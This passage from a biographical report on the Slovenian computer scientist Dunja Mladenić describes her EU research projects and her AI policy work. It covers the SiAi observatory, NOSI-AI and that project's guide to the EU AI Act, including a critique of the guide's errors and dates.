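Mladenić took part in more than 30 EU projects and coordinated one, Sol-Eu-Net, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's biography of her for Odeuropa, a 2021–23 project on smell in cultural heritage. In Odeuropa she worked on the semantic web, the publishing of data online in a form that programs can interpret. She also sat on the management boards of at least four early projects: KDNet and PASCAL, both research networks; SEKT, the project on semantic technologies in which the team developed OntoGen; and CEC-WYS, which promoted women and young people in science.

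The department's own total is much higher. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *An overview of past projects* lists 85 framework programme projects, including those from before the laboratory existed. The institute's *Tekoči projekti* (2018), a page of current projects that the department last updated in November 2025, lists five more.

| Framework programme | Years | Projects | Marked as coordinated by the laboratory or the institute |
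|---|---|---|---|
| FP5 | 1998–2002 | 4 | None |
| FP6 | 2002–2006 | 14 | None |
| FP7 | 2007–2013 | 28 | XLike, NRG4Cast, TOPOSYS |
| Horizon 2020 | 2014–2020 | 31 | ELEXIS |
| Horizon Europe | 2021–2027 | 13 | None |

NRG4Cast was about forecasting energy use, TOPOSYS about the topology of complex systems, and ELEXIS about shared resources for dictionary-makers. The lists do not name the people who ran them, and her biography credits her only with Sol-Eu-Net, so these four count as the laboratory's or the institute's projects, not hers. The lists also don't mark Sol-Eu-Net as coordinated from Ljubljana, which fits Fraunhofer having held the contract. In nearly all the other projects, the department appears to have been one partner among several.

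Many of the department's FP6 projects dealt with ontologies, search and the semantic web. Under Horizon 2020 it joined projects on fish farming, city water supplies, historic silk, public procurement and cyber security. A research group that depends on competitive grants has to follow the topics that funders choose, and general methods for analysing data are useful to almost any consortium. This variety makes the department's work harder to summarise than Mladenić's early research, which focused on one problem for years.

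Four of the Horizon Europe projects should still be running in December 2026. RAIDO, on reliable AI and better use of data, is due to last until the end of 2027. ELIAS, on AI for sustainability, runs until August 2027. PREPARE, which uses AI to group patients so that rehabilitation can suit each one, ends in May 2027. Apriori, on improving the performance of critical components, ends in February 2027. HumAIne, on decisions that people and AI systems make together in changing situations, was due to finish on 30 September 2026. Its theme is close to that of OntoGen and the factory papers.

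Mladenić is also taking part in several national projects that others lead. COBISS lists one on AI for science, which Džeroski heads until September 2027, and one on smell and intangible cultural heritage, a subject close to Odeuropa's. The newest began in March 2026 and uses AI to analyse viruses in hops and the environment.

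## Expert groups, AI monitoring and standards

Mladenić began her policy work in the early 2000s, on the position of women in science. Since 2021 she has also led two national projects on AI policy, one to monitor AI in Slovenia and one to help organisations there apply the EU AI Act.

### Enwise and ONE AI

The European Commission set up the Enwise expert group in 2002, when ten countries in Central and Eastern Europe and the Baltic region were candidates to join the EU. Mladenić represented Slovenia in the group, which studied the careers of women scientists during and after socialism. In its report, *Waste of Talents*, released in early 2004, the group found that women made up a large share of researchers in these countries, but that many worked in poorly funded fields and few reached the top posts. The group published its findings jointly, so it is hard to tell what Mladenić herself contributed.

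The OECD created ONE AI in 2020 to advise it on putting its 2019 principles for trustworthy AI into practice. Members come from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and their advice is not binding on governments. Mladenić had joined by 2023, when the OECD listed her as a speaker from the Jožef Stefan Institute at its conference on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills. Her ONE AI profile covers her career at the institute but doesn't credit her with any particular OECD report or recommendation. Her membership is good evidence of her standing in the field, but it doesn't show that she influenced OECD policy.

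### The 2021 AI programme and the observatory

Slovenia's government approved its first national AI programme on 27 May 2021. The *National Programme to Promote the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Slovenia, 2021) names eleven outside experts who helped the ministries prepare it, including Grobelnik for the Jožef Stefan Institute, Bratko for the Slovenian Academy of Sciences and Arts, and Džeroski for SLAIS. Mladenić is not listed among these experts or the officials who drafted the programme. But the ministries wanted a national platform of Slovenian AI tools, and they gave her team's Text-Garden, the software suite behind OntoGen, as an example.

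The programme had ten objectives and an expected budget of about €110 million over five years. The last was a national observatory to track AI in Slovenia, so that ministries could see which measures worked and change the rest. Target research projects were meant to create the observatory by defining separate indicators for AI research and for the use of AI in companies and public bodies, and by building an online portal.

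From 2021 to 2023 Mladenić led the project to set up the observatory, with a team of twelve that included Grobelnik, Brank and Leskovec. Its working name was SiAi, pronounced "shine". According to COBISS's *Slovenian Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, the team planned to track AI from research to its effects on society across twelve areas: academic publications, patents, open-source projects, publicly funded projects, companies, investments, the labour market, market movements, education programmes, the media, regulation and social impact.

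The data would come from open and commercial sources. The team looked for methods in existing monitors, such as the European Commission's AI Watch, Stanford University's AI Index and the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, and in more general indicators of how digital a country is. The intended users were officials writing policy, companies following the market, educators deciding what to teach, and researchers. Most of the detail would be about Slovenia, with Europe and the rest of the world included mainly for comparison.

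The most ambitious part of the plan was to combine all twelve dimensions in one system, so that users could see how they affected each other and simulate what a new policy might do. For example, the system might estimate how government funding for more AI courses would affect hiring or the number of new companies. As in Mladenić's Causalify project, the hard part would be telling causes from coincidence. Slovenia is also small, with few AI investments or patents in any one year on which to base a simulation.

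It is less clear how much of this the team built. The Slovenian government's next AI strategy, *NSAI 2030*, which ministers were due to adopt on 22 January 2026, suggests that the observatory never became a permanent service. Officials admit in the strategy that weak arrangements for assessment and poorly connected data had made it hard to measure the effects of the 2021 programme. They also report that ministries had worked largely on their own, without central coordination.

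The new strategy provides for an observatory at the Ministry of Digital Transformation, a narrower idea than SiAi. Its first task is to collect indicators that show whether the strategy is meeting its objectives. It will also compare Slovenia with other countries and advise on changes. The ministry plans to publish the indicators, comparisons by sector and open data online, and to link the observatory to a similar one at EU level. The section on the observatory doesn't mention SiAi or the Jožef Stefan Institute.

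The observatory should have steadier support within a ministry than it would as a research project with a fixed end date. But the same ministry coordinates the strategy, so it will host the body that judges its own results. Under the strategy, the observatory is to be independent of the ministries that carry out individual measures, but this only partly addresses the problem.

Mladenić also examined one of SiAi's twelve dimensions, the labour market, in a 2024 study of demand for AI talent written with colleagues.

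### Public trust in AI

From 2022 to 2024 Mladenić took part in a project led by Ivan Bratko on public trust in AI, a subject for which the 2021 programme had called for a target research project. The Government of Slovenia believed that people would accept AI only if they understood roughly how it works, what happens to their data and how its decisions affect them. It acknowledged that this is hard with neural networks, whose reasoning even specialists struggle to trace. It suggested two partial remedies, certifying products against standards and using open-source software that outsiders can inspect. The research was meant to connect these technical questions with legal and ethical principles.

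Bratko's project fits that description and the outlook of the "Ljubljana school" he helped to found. Because Bratko led the project, its conclusions may not reflect Mladenić's own position on trust.

### NOSI-AI and the EU AI Act

From October 2024 to October 2026, Mladenić headed NOSI-AI, a target research project on applying the AI Act in Slovenia. The state research agency and the Ministry of Digital Transformation funded it. COBISS's *NOSI-AI (National Framework for Standardization and Implementation of AI)* lists a team of five: Mladenić, Alenka Guček, Klemen Kenda, Inna Novalija and Maja Škrjanc. Maja Škrjanc and Maruša Škrjanc, both of the institute, wrote the project's guide to the Act, its two reports on standards and its collection of good practice. Mladenić is not a named author of any of these.

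The Act bans a few uses of AI outright and puts most of its detailed duties on high-risk systems. An organisation therefore first has to find out whether its system is one. Škrjanc and Škrjanc (2025), in *Pregled in ocena regulativnega okvira, določenega v Aktu o UI*, the guide to the Act, reduce this to a short test:

1. Is the AI a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, such as those on machinery, lifts and medical devices? And does that product need an independent safety assessment before it goes on sale? If both answers are yes, the system is high-risk. Software that stops a factory robot safely when a worker comes near is an example.
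2. If not, does Annex III list the way people will use the system? This annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. If it does, the system is high-risk unless the provider can show that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
3. If the answer is still no, the system is not high-risk, though other parts of the Act may apply.

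The second step depends on what a system is for, and similar technology can fall on either side of the line. Škrjanc and Škrjanc give several examples:

| Area | Usually not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Checking that a face matches the phone's owner | Searching for a face among many people |
| Finance | Detecting fraud | Rating a person's creditworthiness |
| Employment | Suggesting tasks under constant human supervision | Filtering job applications or rating performance |
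| Education | Giving students feedback as they learn | Deciding on admission or final grades |

This is a useful first check, but it leaves out two things. The product route also covers AI systems that are themselves regulated products, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains, so a program that analyses medical scans could pass the first step and still be high-risk. The guide also omits the Act's rules on the exception in the second step. The Act gives specific grounds for it, such as the system performing only a narrow procedural task, and never allows it for systems that profile people. The guide instead calls for a general justification with full technical documentation and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which is more than the Act requires for this purpose.

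For high-risk systems, the guide covers the Act's duties on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security, and turns each into something an organisation can check. In a sample risk register entry, a system's true positive rate may differ by at most three percentage points between groups. If a recruitment program correctly picked out 90% of the suitable men, it would have to pick out at least 87% of the suitable women. The figure is only an illustration, as the Act sets no such limit.

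### Errors and changed dates

The guide is less reliable on who has to check a high-risk system before it goes on the market. Authorities presume that a system meets the matching requirements of the Act if its provider follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Škrjanc and Škrjanc write that where no such standards exist, the provider must bring in a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products. Among the systems listed in Annex III, that rule applies only to biometric ones. Providers of the others, such as recruitment software, do the assessment themselves with or without standards. A company that relied on the guide could pay for outside certification it doesn't need.

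The guide also has smaller faults. It cites the duties of importers and distributors as Articles 26 and 27, their numbers in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but they are Articles 23 and 24 in the final Act. It still contains two placeholders reading "complete this". Anyone using the guide should therefore check its legal details against the Act.

Its dates need the most care. Two chapters give 2 August 2027 as the start date for the duties on all high-risk systems. A later chapter gives that date only for the product route and a date one year earlier for nearly everything else, which was correct at the time. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research gives the new dates and a later deadline for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under official supervision.

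| | Guide, chapters 4 and 7 | Guide, chapter 10 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandbox running | No date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The guide, dated March 2025, predates the amendment, but its chapters already contradicted each other. After the postponement, none of the high-risk duties apply until more than a year after NOSI-AI ended, so it is too early to tell whether its advice works in practice.

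Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment was largely cosmetic and mainly gave the EU more time, and that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. If she is right about how little changed, the amendment has not made most of the guide's advice on classification and duties any more out of date, and only the timetable needs replacing.

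### The list of standards

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy or effective human oversight without giving the technical details, which it leaves largely to standards. NOSI-AI's catalogue, *Seznam standardov za preverjanje skladnosti rešitev UI* (Škrjanc and Škrjanc, 2025), sorts the available documents by the body that issued them. For each it explains the purpose, the connection with the Act, what it means for high-risk systems and how to get a copy. The guide matches many of the same standards to particular duties:

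| Subject | Standard | What it helps an organisation do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall management | ISO/IEC 42001 | Assign responsibility for AI and review how it is used |
| Risk | ISO/IEC 23894 | Identify, assess and reduce risks |
| Data | ISO/IEC 5259-1 and 5259-3 | Measure and manage data quality |
| Human oversight | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Make sure people can override or stop a system |
| Security | ETSI TS 104 223 | Protect models and data from attack |
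| Bias | IEEE 7003 | Test for unfair differences between groups |

These are sensible to follow, but none gives the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. The Commission asked for harmonised standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, European Parliament Research could report only one, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Organisations can use the catalogue for now, but it will need revising as the European standards appear.

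In *Seznam relevantnih EU in mednarodnih standardov in predlog za pripravo nacionalnih standardov* (2025, expanded in February 2026), Škrjanc and Škrjanc picked six areas where Slovenia could add its own guidance, because a long catalogue doesn't show a small company where to begin. The areas are a minimum set of documents and evidence for every AI system, human oversight, data quality, basic security, transparency together with privacy and bias, and interoperability. For each, they proposed a type of national document, such as a template or a set of contract terms. These are proposals for the Slovenian Institute for Standardization and others to discuss, and they don't have the status of national standards.

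### Recommendations for Slovenia

The guide's advice to organisations starts with a 90-day plan. In the first month, an organisation lists its AI systems, classifies them provisionally and decides who is responsible for each. In the second, it sets up a basic management system and tries out its impact assessments. In the third, it starts monitoring, trains key staff and carries out a first internal audit. Škrjanc and Škrjanc also recommend an "artefact passport" for every model and dataset, a record of its origin, versions, licences, test results and known limits. Such a record would be useful beyond legal compliance, because an organisation that doesn't know which data went into a model can't easily find out why the model has gone wrong.

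They suggested that the state name the responsible authorities, create a coordinating committee and consider a national register of high-risk systems. They also wanted a help desk for small companies and public bodies, with ready-made forms and model terms for public tenders. They thought Slovenia could do much of this within 12 to 18 months, though they warned that a shortage of qualified staff and delays to European standards, which did occur, might slow it down.

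*Dobre prakse uvajanja UI sistemov* (Škrjanc and Škrjanc, 2025) adds four detailed examples of good practice from abroad. One is a tool at France Travail, the French public employment service, that helps advisers find suitable courses for jobseekers in a catalogue of more than 20,000. A language model suggests courses after searching the catalogue and the jobseeker's profile, and the adviser decides which to recommend. France Travail runs the model on its own systems, which keeps personal data away from an outside supplier but leaves the agency responsible for security and updates. The other examples are a Norwegian project on detecting money laundering without pooling banks' data, a shared AI platform for the French civil service, and a Helsinki chatbot that answers questions about summer job vouchers.

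Škrjanc and Škrjanc chose cases with detailed official documentation so that readers could copy specific procedures. But none of the four cases is Slovenian, and a small Slovenian agency may not have the staff to run its own language model as France Travail does.

### Public statements

In May 2018 Mladenić gave an interview on AI in medicine to The Slovenia Times, an English-language newspaper, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Dunja Mladenić gives interview for The Slovenia Times* (2018). She also took part in a panel on how the media misrepresent AI and what to do about it, with the AI researchers Luc Steels and Fausto Giunchiglia and the Slovenian science journalist Renata Dacinger. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Dunja Mladenic participating at panel on The Mis-portrayal of AI* lists the topic and speakers but not their arguments, so it doesn't show how Mladenić herself judges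 the media coverage.

Grobelnik's public statements in 2026 have been about the much bigger question of whether people could lose control of AI. NOSI-AI dealt with control in a more limited sense. Škrjanc and Škrjanc advise that trained staff must be able to reject a system's output or shut it down safely. This advice concerns a legal duty for systems in ordinary use and does not show what Mladenić thinks about the risks of far more capable AI.
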